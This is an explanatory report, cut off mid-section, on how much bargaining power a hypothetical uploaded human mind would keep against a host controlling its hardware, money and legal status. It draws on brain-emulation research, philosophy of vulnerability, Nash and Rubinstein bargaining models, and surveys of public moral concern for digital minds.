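# What bargaining power an uploaded person keeps when the host controls the hardware, the money and the law

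## What an uploaded person depends on its host for

An uploaded person is hypothetical software that emulates a particular person's brain, and so continues or copies that person's mind. Some authors call such a person an "emulation", an "em" or a "sim". The software needs computers to run on, and somebody else may own them. Whoever controls those computers is the uploaded person's host, which could be a company, a state, a laboratory or a relative. The host would hold the person's mind as data. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether an uploaded person could still bargain with its host, leave it, or have any say in its own treatment.

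### Uploading and how far it has come

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes several procedures. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate single neurons and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could read a living brain in the same detail without damaging it, and Chalmers does not expect one soon. Many expect the destructive method to come first. It would leave no biological original to speak for the uploaded person or pay its bills.

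An upload must do more than imitate somebody convincingly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

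Nobody has uploaded a human being. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this is 0.00007% of a whole brain, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). But Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the group had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

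Work on the fruit fly is much further along. Researchers have a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of its roughly 140,000 neurons, and in March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company had joined published models of the fly's brain to a virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and fed on screen. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the walking and grooming were routines built into the body model that the brain model only switched on. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that such a video proves little. The team wired a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body, trained the combination and got it to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report,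 conceded that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a connectome leaves out the strength of each synapse, the delay across it and the electrical properties of each cell, and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. A human upload would fail if these missing details held what makes one person's memories different from another's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", and Schons gives a similar estimate.

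Philosophers also dispute whether an uploaded person would be conscious. Chalmers contrasts biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, with functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation. He sides with the functionalists, using the example of gradual uploading. If engineers replaced neurons one by one with perfect substitutes, he argues, the subject's behaviour would never change, and it is hard to believe that consciousness would vanish at a single swap or fade away while the subject sincerely reported that nothing had happened. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on how neurons exchange information between electrical and chemical formats, in which case a copy of the wiring might have no experience.

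A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was scanned. Chalmers imagines that Dave's brain survives the scan, so that BioDave and DigiDave both remember Dave's life. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. If so, DigiDave is a different person, and it is not obvious why destroying BioDave should turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, though he would hesitate before trying it.

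The question of bargaining power arises only if an uploaded person is conscious and is a person, and this report assumes both from here on. The argument does not depend on whether the uploaded person is the same individual as the biological one, but a court that decided they were different individuals could leave the uploaded person without the savings it remembers earning.

### What the host controls

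An uploaded person is a running process and stops when the electricity or the processors do. Schons estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest neuron models. Hardware may get cheaper, but if the requirement is anywhere near that number, few uploaded people could own the hardware they run on. Unlike someone who is starving, an uploaded person who is stopped does not weaken or notice anything, and can resume years later in the middle of a thought if the host has saved their state.

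The ability to pause a person therefore gives the host power by itself. A paused person feels no pain and doesn't experience the lost time, but meanwhile its friends age, its contracts lapse and its deadline for an appeal passes. Slowing the person down has the same effects to a lesser degree. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, and at that speed a person would live about three days in a calendar year. Speeding the person up also isolates it, because at a hundred times normal speed it would wait a hundred days for a reply that takes one day to arrive. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal with the non-digital world, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report of one of his talks.

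The host can also save, copy, restore and delete the person as a file. A snapshot is a stored state from which the person can restart. On Schons's figure of one to 100 kilobytes for a simple model neuron, a snapshot of 86 billion neurons would take between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes, which is a lot for a household but not for a data centre. If the host starts that snapshot on other machines, it creates a second person with the same memories, skills and secrets, and the first feels nothing. The host can also rewind the person by restarting it from an earlier snapshot, so that it does not remember what happened since. It would then forget any grievance or half-made plan from that period, though anybody outside who had heard of it would still know. Deletion is final only when the host destroys every snapshot, so a copy held by someone else would prevent it.

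Editing an uploaded person takes knowledge of neuroscience that copying, pausing or deleting the file does not. To remove one belief, or to make somebody content with bad terms, the host has to know which parts of the model to alter. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring a brain's function from its structure among the unsolved problems. Researchers might solve it while developing the first human emulation, or they might not, in which case a host could have a working uploaded person for years before it could edit one precisely. Crude changes, comparable to drugging somebody, would presumably come sooner. Chomanski illustrates the mature power with a biological person who has a hidden implant. The implant has a kill switch and a remote control that can turn its bearer from cheerful to depressed or from highly intelligent to below average.

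An emulated brain needs a body and surroundings, which the host also supplies. Everything the person sees and hears is data that the host can write, so the person cannot learn the date by looking out of a window and may be unable to tell a real visitor from an invented one. The person's messages leave through the host's network. Unless cryptography prevents it, the host can read, delay, drop or rewrite them, and can compose the replies.

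The host's remaining power comes from money and law. Computing costs money, and a host that controls the person's account can block a payment and then cite the unpaid bill as the reason for switching the person off. The host also chooses where to keep its machines. Sandberg warned in the same talk that people might treat an emulation as a non-person without legal protection. A host could look for a country whose courts took that view and move the data there without the person noticing.

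### Vulnerability and its degrees

In a passage from *Ethics of brain emulations* that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg (2014) writes that anybody with access to the system can erase or change the software and data that make up an emulated person and its mental states. The person has no self-contained body and depends for survival on "hardware they might not have causal control over". It can also suffer violations it cannot detect, such as illicit copying. Sandberg proposes legal and technical remedies. Those with access would include an employee with a password or an intruder, as well as the host's management.

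In a 2015 paper that Chomanski also quotes, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the operator of a simulated world with a god. The operator can adjust the psychology of the beings inside it, send them disasters, resurrect their dead, and change their past by going back to a save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that someone with such "godlike powers" also has a god's obligations. This is plausible as ethics, but an obligation that nobody enforces gives the uploaded person no bargaining power. The comparison also overstates the operator's power, because the operator has to pay for electricity and is subject to some state's laws.

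Chomanski takes his definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, if B can get it only from A, and if A may withhold it at will. Vrousalis's definition is all-or-nothing. Chomanski reserves it for "extreme vulnerability" and lets each condition vary by degree. B is less vulnerable if there are other independent suppliers, so ten data centres under one owner would count as one supplier. B is also less vulnerable if the thing is helpful but not essential, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

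This works well for electricity and processors. An uploaded person cannot run without them, but a second host or a binding contract would make it less dependent on its present host. It works less well for protection from copying and editing, because everyone who holds the person's data has to leave it alone. Storing a snapshot with a second host protects the person against deletion by the first, but also gives another party the means to copy or edit it.

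Chomanski considers the objection that adults often accept vulnerability, as in love and friendship, and are better off for it. He replies that people choose their friends and do not usually need them to stay alive. Air passengers do put their lives in other people's hands, but they choose to, and only for a few hours, whereas a newly created emulation did not choose its dependence. The reply is weaker for somebody who asked to be uploaded, and Chomanski allows that if uploading preserves identity, people could contract for protection beforehand. Even then, an uploaded person may be unable to withdraw consent later without the host's cooperation.

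### Exit, voice and legal claim

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when a firm or organisation serves them badly. They can leave (exit) or stay and protest (voice). A complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave. For an uploaded person, exit means moving to another host or, in the extreme case, ceasing to run. Voice covers protest, persuasion and refusal to cooperate, directed at the host or the public.

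A claim that a court will enforce is a third source of leverage. It can work even on a host that would not miss the uploaded person and does not care what that person thinks, because the court imposes the consequences. The victim does not have to bring the case. For emulated animals, which cannot complain or leave, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

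The host's powers affect each of these. The uploaded person cannot move unless the host releases their data, and a protest reaches nobody if the host blocks the message. A court can help only if it hears of the case, accepts that the uploaded person has rights, and has authority over whoever runs the machines.

Chomanski compares the uploaded person with a very small child, who depends for survival on people it did not choose. The degree of dependence is roughly similar, but an uploaded person may have an adult's abilities from the start and, unlike a child, remain dependent for as long as it exists. A bond with their children also tends to restrain parents, and Chomanski thinks a similar bond between emulations and their creators is unlikely.

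An uploaded person depends on its host for more than a prisoner depends on prison staff. The staff control a prisoner's food, visitors and letters, but not his mind. He remembers what a guard did last week and can tell a lawyer about it, and if he refuses to work or eat, the staff have to deal with the refusal. A host could rewind an uploaded person to the day before it refused. Most prisoners also have a release date, set by a court rather than the jailer.

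An uploaded person who pays for computing is like a tenant paying rent, but has more to lose if the host ends the contract. Tenants can give notice and complain, and in many countries a landlord needs a court order to evict them. Eviction can be a disaster, but the tenant is still alive, keeps his memories and can look for another home. An uploaded person whose host ends the contract stops running unless another host has already received its data, and even then the old host may still have a copy that it can start.

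## How bargaining theory measures the person's position

An uploaded person would lose more than a tenant would if their contract ended. Bargaining theory predicts what two parties will agree on from what each would get without an agreement, so this larger loss weakens the person's position even while the contract is running. Each of the host's powers changes those payoffs, and the size of the change shows how much the power is worth to the host.

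### Nash's solution

The standard theory of bargaining comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considers two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way and must agree on one of them. One of his examples is negotiation between an employer and a union. He lists conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and proves that only one outcome meets them all, without modelling how the two sides haggle.

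Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list four conditions for a bargaining outcome. The outcome should not depend on the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction. There should be no alternative that both parties would prefer. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome. Finally, parties in identical positions should do equally well. The only outcome that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. A party's gain is what it gets beyond its disagreement payoff, the amount it receives while there is no agreement.

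Suppose an uploaded person does work worth 100 a day to its host and costs 40 a day to run, which leaves 60 a day to divide. If they disagree, the host pauses the person and the work stops, so both disagreement payoffs are 0. Multiplying the two shares gives 800 for a split of 40 and 20, and 900 for an even split. No other split gives a higher product, so each side gets 30. The person might take its 30 as savings, free time or a faster processor.

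When both sides value money in the same simple way, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining gain. If P is the person's disagreement payoff and H is the host's, then

person's payoff = P + (60 − P − H) / 2 = 30 + (P − H) / 2.

Now suppose the host has a copy of the person that is willing to work for only its running costs, and that using the copy loses the host 2 a day. The host can earn 58 a day during a dispute, so agreement with the original adds only 2, of which the person gets 1. The person's work is still worth 100 a day, but the host can now get nearly all of that without the person's consent.

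These figures count only money, with 0 standing for not running at all. Someone who enjoys being alive has more to lose, so the more they value living, the less the host has to pay them. If living is worth 40 a day to the person apart from any pay, the two sides have 100 to divide and the person's half is 50. The person gets 40 of that from running, so the host pays only 10.

Fear of a breakdown also lowers the person's share. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that attitudes to risk determine the outcome in Nash's models. Suppose the first few units of pay matter far more to the person than later ones, so that its satisfaction rises with the square root of its pay, while the host values every unit equally. The product is then highest when the person gets 20 and the host 40.

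### Outside options

The person can benefit from another host's offer only by ending the negotiation and leaving. Economists call such an alternative an outside option. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complain in *An outside option experiment* that economists have often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. They argue that an outside option affects the deal only if the party would do better by taking it. In their laboratory test, this prediction performed well against the conventional one.

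Suppose another host offers the person 20 a day. If the 20 were a disagreement payoff, the person would get 20 plus half of the remaining 40, for a total of 40. As an outside option, the offer changes nothing, because the present host knows that nobody would give up 30 to get 20. The present host would have to match an offer of 45, so the person would get 45 and the host would keep 15. If the person could collect the 45 throughout the dispute, it would get 52.5.

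The same distinction applies to the host's replacement copy. If the host can use the copy only by giving up the original for good, the copy is an outside option, so the host gets exactly 58 and the person gets 2. The person gets 1 only if the copy can work during the dispute. That would usually be possible, since pausing the original frees its processors.

Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar distinction from axioms, for bargaining in which groups of parties can make their own deals. Like Nash, they subtract disagreement payoffs before dividing the gain, but they treat what a group, such as the person and a rival host, could secure by itself as a constraint on the result.

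When a party can leave also matters. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, calls this arrangement a bazaar and compares it with a "high-tech market", in which the party that made the offer can also leave after a refusal. In theory, this makes the other side's threat to hold out effectively empty, and whoever proposes first gets much more. Sloof's experiment supported the theory once he allowed for subjects who disliked unequal outcomes. A host that can switch to a copy as soon as the person refuses its offer has this advantage. But a survey by Binmore and colleagues cites Avner Shaked's result that such a market has several equilibria, and the other side believes the threat that an offer is final in only some of them.

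The offer of 45 was also a fixed sum, but a real person would have to bargain with the second host too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers and chooses which to approach in each round. The uploaded person is like this seller if its present host values its work at 60 after costs and a second host, with less efficient machines, values it at 45. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, the person stays with the present host and its pay approaches 45 as the loss from delay shrinks.

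If the parties react to earlier rounds, the person could end up with anything from 30 to 60. The person gets less when everyone expects it to return to whichever host it has just failed to agree with, because neither host then has much fear of losing it to the other. An uploaded person that had lived with one host for years might well create this expectation. It gets more when the present host believes that a refusal would send the person into a long and fruitless negotiation with the rival. If chance decides which host the person meets in each round, the person's pay cannot fall below 37.5 in the limit, though it can still fall below 45. Abreu and Manea show that two further conditions bring the pay back to 45. After a failed negotiation, the chance of a deal with that same host must not jump dramatically, and the person must not approach a host in the hope of failing. These results hold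 only if the present host would let the person go.

### Threats

Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which does not fit a host. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases involving threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. These threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then divide the gain from agreement as in the 1950 model.

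Suppose the host threatens to make the person's surroundings so unpleasant during a dispute that each day is worth −50 to the person. Agreement then spares the person that harm as well as producing 60, so the total gain is 110. Each side gets half the gain, which leaves the person with −50 plus 55, or 5, and the host with 55, without the threat being carried out. If the threat would make each day worth −100, the gain is 160 and the person ends up with −20. The host gets 80, more than the 60 the work is worth after costs. The host could get this much by imposing terms that make the person's life worse than not running, such as endless shifts in the cheapest possible surroundings.

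A person who can stop running does not have to accept −20, because stopping is an outside option worth 0. The host therefore has to leave the person at least 0 and can keep no more than 60. The ability to stop adds nothing against the milder threat, because the person already gets 5. It matters only when the threatened harm is worse than −60.

The person would do better still if it could pause itself during a dispute and resume afterwards. It would then never experience the threatened harm, so its disagreement payoff would return to 0 and its share to 30. Neither ability helps if the host can restart the person from a snapshot at will.

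The threat of −50 leaves the person with 5 only if the harm costs the host nothing. But the host has to run the upload to make the person suffer, which costs 40 a day at normal speed and produces no work. The disagreement payoffs are then −50 for the person and −40 for the host, and the person gets 25. A host that could do the same harm in a few minutes of running time would save most of that cost.

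The person may have threats of its own. If it could spoil stored work worth 20 to the host, its payoff would rise from 30 to 40. If the host had a working copy, the person's payoff would instead fall from 30 to 1. A threat of −50 that the host could carry out at no loss to itself would lower it from 30 to 5. The copy and the threat together would lower it to −24, unless the person could stop.

### Patience and clock speed

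Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) describes the steps by which the parties reach a deal, which Nash's formula leaves out. The parties take turns proposing a division, and the one who receives a proposal either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. The number of rounds has no limit, but both sides prefer to settle early. A discount factor measures how strong this preference is. With a factor of 0.9, a share that arrives one round later is worth 90 per cent of the same share now.

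Suppose the host proposes first and wants to keep a share x of the gain. It has to leave the person as much as the person could expect from refusing and making a counter-offer. The person, in turn, would have to leave the host as much as the host could expect from refusing that. If h is the host's discount factor and p the person's, then 1 − x = p(1 − hx), and therefore

host's share = (1 − p) / (1 − hp).

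When both discount factors are 0.9, the host gets about 53 per cent. The host gains the extra 3 points by proposing first, and this advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter. The parties settle on the first offer because both can foresee what a refusal would bring. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes small.

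A host can change how long a round feels to the person. If it runs the person ten times faster between offers, the person experiences ten times as much waiting, and its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The host's share rises to about 95 per cent, and the person gets about 3 of the 60, instead of about 28 at normal speed.

Slowing the person down has the opposite effect. At a tenth of normal speed, the person's discount factor rises to about 0.99 and the host's share falls to about 10 per cent. If the host pauses the person completely between offers, the person feels no delay and the factor approaches 1. In this model, the host's share then approaches zero, because only the host has to wait. Speeding the person up also costs more than slowing or pausing, because it takes extra computing.

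All of this assumes that the person discounts in subjective time, so that ten days of experienced waiting count the same whether they take ten calendar days or one. Nobody knows whether an uploaded person would. Someone who wants to be at a daughter's wedding cares how much calendar time passes, however short the wait feels. With good books and company, a person running fast might hardly mind a wait that feels long.

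Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky distinguish two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that negotiations break down. If the person wants to settle because the host may go bankrupt, that risk depends on calendar time, so the person's clock speed doesn't affect it.

In another version of his model, Rubinstein gives each side a fixed cost for every round. If the host proposes first and its cost per round is lower than the person's, the host gets the whole gain. If the host's cost is higher, it gets only as much as one round costs the person. A person that pays for its own running time while it negotiates could therefore lose the whole gain, unless the dispute costs the host even more, for instance through missed deliveries.

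Rewinding the person does not help the host in the version with discount factors. In equilibrium, the person refuses any offer below a fixed threshold, regardless of what happened before. A rewound person would refuse the same offer again and would not remember the wait, while the host would have suffered another round of delay. Real people are less consistent, so a host might keep rewinding until the person happened to be in a mood to accept less.

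People also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome, and that subjects tended to refuse unfair offers. An emulation of a human brain would presumably share this tendency. If the host knew that the person would turn down 3 out of 60 even if refusing left them worse off, it would have to offer more than the formula predicts.

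### What the models leave out

Nash's model of threats works only if the parties cannot take their threats back. In the 1994 seminar, John Harsanyi included the ability to make irrevocable threats in the definition of a cooperative game. But once a dispute has begun, a host that carries out its threat pays to run a suffering person and gets no work in return. If the person is sure that the host would not carry it out, the person's disagreement payoff is 0 and they get 30.

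Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat of this kind fails unless the threatener can give itself a reason to carry it out and show that it has done so. A host could do this by automating the punishment and giving up the power to cancel it, or by pledging its reputation. Schelling observes that a party with many other negotiations can convincingly refuse a concession, because it would have to offer everyone the same. A host with thousands of uploaded people is in that position, but each of them has only one host to negotiate with.

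The host may not believe the person's threat to stop for good either, because stopping would end the person's own share as well as the host's. Schelling gives the example of a man on a doorstep who says he will stab himself unless he gets ten dollars, and who is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. An uploaded person could try to look equally desperate. Schelling also describes more deliberate ways for people to commit themselves, such as making a public promise or negotiating through an agent with fixed instructions.

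These methods need an audience and a promise that the person cannot undo. A host can block the announcement or rewind the person to before the promise. Schelling adds that someone who expects a threat can sometimes avoid it by being unreachable. An uploaded person cannot do this while the host supplies everything the person sees and hears, but the host can ignore the person's messages and so never learn of the commitment.

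Economists have tried to model bargaining without irrevocable threats, with mixed results. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) modelled Nash's threat game as a series of offers, with and without commitment, and recovered the standard results only by adding assumptions. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave Nash's solution a firmer basis in repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. But an uploaded person may not be able to enforce a contract, in which case the host could agree to pay 30 and later pay 5.

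Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the payoffs in each round of a dispute depend on what both parties do in that round. This suits an uploaded person, since every day the host would choose whether to pause, run or hurt the person, and the person would choose whether to work. If the players are patient enough, the model can have several equilibria, some with delays that leave both sides worse off even though both are rational and fully informed. With several equilibria, there may be no single figure for what the person gets.

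Private information would probably favour the host. Nash assumes that each side fully knows the other's preferences. A host with a snapshot could come close to this by testing offers on a copy, finding the lowest one the copy accepts and making that offer to the original. The person knows only what the host lets it see. If the host convinces the person that its work is worth 50 a day when the true figure is 100, the person will think there is only 10 to divide and may be satisfied with 5.

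All these models also take the parties' preferences as given. A host that could edit the person precisely might make it content with nothing, or so impatient that the host would not need to speed it up. The person might then be doing very well by its new preferences but be worse off by its old ones than if it had stopped. An economist would have no stable set of preferences from which to calculate its gain. Before the edit, the person would have good reason to bargain for a promise that the host would leave its preferences alone. But the host does not need the person's agreement to edit it, and would make that promise only if the person had something else to offer or another way to hold the host to it.

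## The view that the uploaded person keeps no leverage

A host that wanted a contented worker could look for a person who was already docile and make as many copies as its hardware could run. It might not need to edit anybody. The economist Bryan Caplan described such a future in a July 2016 blog post replying to Robin Hanson, another economist, whose book *The Age of Em* is about an economy of emulations. Caplan expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

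### Caplan's argument

Caplan first says he expects people to feel little empathy for emulations. He thinks human empathy evolved mainly to help people cooperate with one another, which is why they feel only mild empathy for other animals. In his view, most people would not see an emulation as human, and their legal systems would not treat it as human.

At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. If neither morality nor law stopped them, they would decide out of self-interest, and slavery would be an option. The only selfish reason Caplan sees for an employer to reject slavery is that employers do not know how much a worker can do. Cheap copying removes that reason, because an employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and see what they achieved. The employer could then order every other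 copy to do as well or suffer horrible pain.

Caplan also expects the arrangement to last. As the economy of emulations grew, treating them well would cost more and more. Employers would have little reason to fear an organised revolt, because they would have bred their workers for docility, as farmers breed animals.

Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious. He thinks the outcome would be great if they are not, because humans would be rich and safe and nobody would suffer, but if they are conscious, his prediction about employers describes a catastrophe. The prediction holds in either case, since an emulation that merely behaved as if it feared pain would work just as hard.

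The argument is about workers whom employers choose. Somebody who uploaded to survive a terminal illness may be stubborn, but docile copies would still compete with them for work. In the earlier example, a willing copy cut the original's share from 30 to 1 or 2. Any docile person with the same skills could replace the original, even if they aren't a copy.

### What a worker's private information is worth

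Workers usually know better than their employers how hard a job is for them, and this raises their pay. Suppose a job is worth 100 to a host, and a worker wants 5 for each hour of effort. A slow worker needs eight hours and will accept 40, while a fast worker needs five and will accept 25. If the host cannot tell them apart, only fast workers will accept an offer of 25. Offering 40 to everybody is more profitable unless more than 80 per cent of workers are fast. A fast worker then gets 15 more than the least they would accept, which economists call an information rent.

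A host that times a few test copies learns that the job takes this worker five hours, and offers 25 in pay. In Caplan's version, the worker loses the 25 as well, because the host threatens pain instead of offering pay. Threats also work better once the host knows what the worker can do. A master who doesn't know this cannot tell laziness from honest failure, so he sometimes punishes people who did their best. Workers who expect punishment either way have little reason to try.

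However, testing two dozen copies for a day costs 960 if each copy costs 40 a day to run. If each worker then saves the host 15 a day, a host with one worker needs 64 days to recover the cost, and a host with 64 copies doing the same job needs one day. A host whose jobs changed every day would never recover the cost, because it would have to test two dozen copies on each new job before assigning it.

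Peter McCluskey made a related objection in the comments on Caplan's post. He argued that an owner can learn much from test copies only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay so over long periods of the emulations' subjective time. He added that fast emulations would be hard to supervise. A human owner who checked once a day would see a typical worker once every three or four years of the worker's subjective time, and McCluskey compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. If the host appointed other emulations as supervisors, he expects they would sympathise with their staff as human managers do.

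His point about supervision depends on emulations running more than a thousand times faster than people. If they ran at human speed, the owner could watch them as closely as any employer watches staff. The point about uniform tasks holds at any speed.

### Shared weaknesses and engineered consent

A host could also use test copies to learn how to manipulate somebody. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that experiments on exact copies could identify psychological vulnerabilities. An attacker could perfect a method on a few copies and then use it on the whole "copy clan". A host might try flattery on one copy and a threat to its family on another, and keep whatever worked. Copies that had lived apart for years would probably react less alike, so the host would do best to act soon after copying.

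A host that cared about its reputation might want the uploaded person's agreement as well as obedience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it. But they do not think consent reliably protects even a mind as capable as a human adult, because someone may have engineered the consent, or an unusually compliant individual may copy itself to meet market demand until its copies form an enormous exploited underclass.

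The underclass could arise without any tampering, because each copy might sincerely agree to its terms. If one person in a million were willing to work for nothing, this would hardly affect an ordinary labour market, since that person can fill only one job. As emulations, copies of the same person could fill every job that person was able to do, and everyone else in those jobs would have to compete with them.

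Rewinding would let a host engineer consent without understanding the brain at all. Suppose a person would accept a bad contract in 1 of 1,000 slightly varied restarts. The host has to vary something, such as the wording or the person's mood, because the same program with the same inputs gives the same answer. If p is the chance of acceptance on each try and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one acceptance in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

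If the person has a 0.001 chance of signing in any one run, the chance that they sign at least once is 63 per cent after 1,000 runs, 95 per cent after 3,000 and 99.3 per cent after 5,000. The host keeps the run in which the person signed and deletes the others, so the person remembers one offer and one decision to accept it.

This need not be expensive. If the person takes an hour to consider each offer and costs 40 a day to run, the 1,000 tries needed on average would cost about 1,670. A contract that cut the person's pay from 30 a day to 5 would repay that in 67 days. The host could also learn from the refusals, and if that raised the chance of acceptance to 1 in 100, it would need only 459 tries to be 99 per cent sure of a signature. The method fails only if p is zero, meaning that the person would refuse every wording in every mood.

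When a host can rewind an uploaded person and repeat an offer until they sign, the signature is almost no evidence about the terms. Suppose people accept a fair contract 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time. If the host makes a single offer, acceptance is 900 times as likely with a fair contract as with a bad one, so a signature gives an outsider good reason to think the terms are fair. A host that can make 5,000 tries will almost certainly get a signature in either case. An outsider who began by thinking a fair contract and a bad one equally likely should still think so, to within half a percentage point. The signature would be useful evidence again if the outsider knew how many tries the host had made, or if a technical limit prevented rewinding.

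Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a more thorough kind of engineering in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. A company builds Emma, an emulation, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, its engineers erase her memory of it, adjust her parameters and test her again. They often roll her back to states in which she works well. For many office tasks, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. Bradley and Saad use the story to illustrate wrongs that a developer could easily commit, not to forecast how companies will typically treat emulations.

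Bradley and Saad doubt that the company could justify the process by making Emma agree to it. She would have to consent before the process had made her willing. The company also deceives her throughout, so her consent could not be informed. And because it keeps altering her mind, her agreement at one stage does not guarantee her agreement at the next.

An uploaded person has one advantage over Emma, because they were an adult beforehand and could agree to the treatment or refuse it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of the person approve or veto later changes to their mind. But a host that held the saved state could restart it repeatedly until it approved. The veto would protect the person only if someone other than the host controlled the saved state.

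### Whether the public would be indifferent

Caplan predicts that people and legal systems will not see emulations as human. The rest of his argument assumes this, because its economic steps apply only where there are no moral or legal barriers. He supports the prediction with an evolutionary explanation of empathy but cites no evidence about attitudes to emulations. Bradley and Saad assume public indifference in Emma's story, so the story does not support the prediction either.

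Surveys partly support Caplan. In the experiments reported in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans, and on average judged them about as conscious as an ant. *Substratism* reports five studies, with 2,129 participants, in which people granted AIs little moral concern even when researchers described the AIs as indistinguishable from humans. The title is the paper's term for this bias, which concerns what a mind is made of. People who scored high on it tended to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charitable giving.

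Uploaded people may fare better than other digital minds. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed the American public for the Sentience Institute in 2021 and 2023, collecting 3,500 responses. Of the kinds of AI listed, exact digital copies of human brains drew the most moral concern. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, participants also rated an AI as more conscious when it was described as an exact digital copy of a human brain. Their ratings rose most when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that human's memories, which is close to the gradual uploading that Chalmers describes. A person whose family had watched them being uploaded might get far more sympathy than one of ten thousand copies of a stranger.

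Much of the indifference may come from disbelief that software can feel. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) finds broad agreement that AIs would deserve some moral consideration if they were sentient, though less than humans. It also notes that a similar survey by the same institute, on factory farming, failed to replicate. If disbelief is the reason, evidence could change people's minds, and participants in the AI survey did give higher ratings when experts vouched for an AI's consciousness. Caplan's evolutionary explanation suggests that attitudes would be harder to change.

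Behaviour is a better test of sympathy than a survey, because survey respondents give up nothing by expressing it. *Moral Concern for AI* describes a three-round game in which 498 Americans could earn a small bonus each round by harming GPT-4o, which then vividly simulated suffering. Most doubted that AIs can suffer, yet they harmed it in an average of only 1.4 of the three rounds. This counts against complete indifference, although people still took the small bonus nearly half the time. Customers of an emulation company would save more money and would not witness the suffering. Bradley and Saad make a similar comparison with meat, where many shoppers seem to prefer a lower price to better treatment of the animals.

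None of these studies tested how people would treat a real uploaded person, and what most people think does not determine what a court will enforce. The studies show wide disagreement. In the consciousness experiments, many participants rated the most advanced systems very low and others rated them very high. Caplan's argument holds only if nearly every place with suitable computers lacks barriers, or if hosts can move to the places without them.

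### Whether copies could refuse together

If every copy refused to work whenever the original did, the host would earn nothing during a dispute, and the person's share would rise from 1 back to 30. Copies have an advantage over ordinary strikers because a person could decide before being copied never to work for less than 30 a day, and every copy would wake up remembering the decision and the reasons for it.

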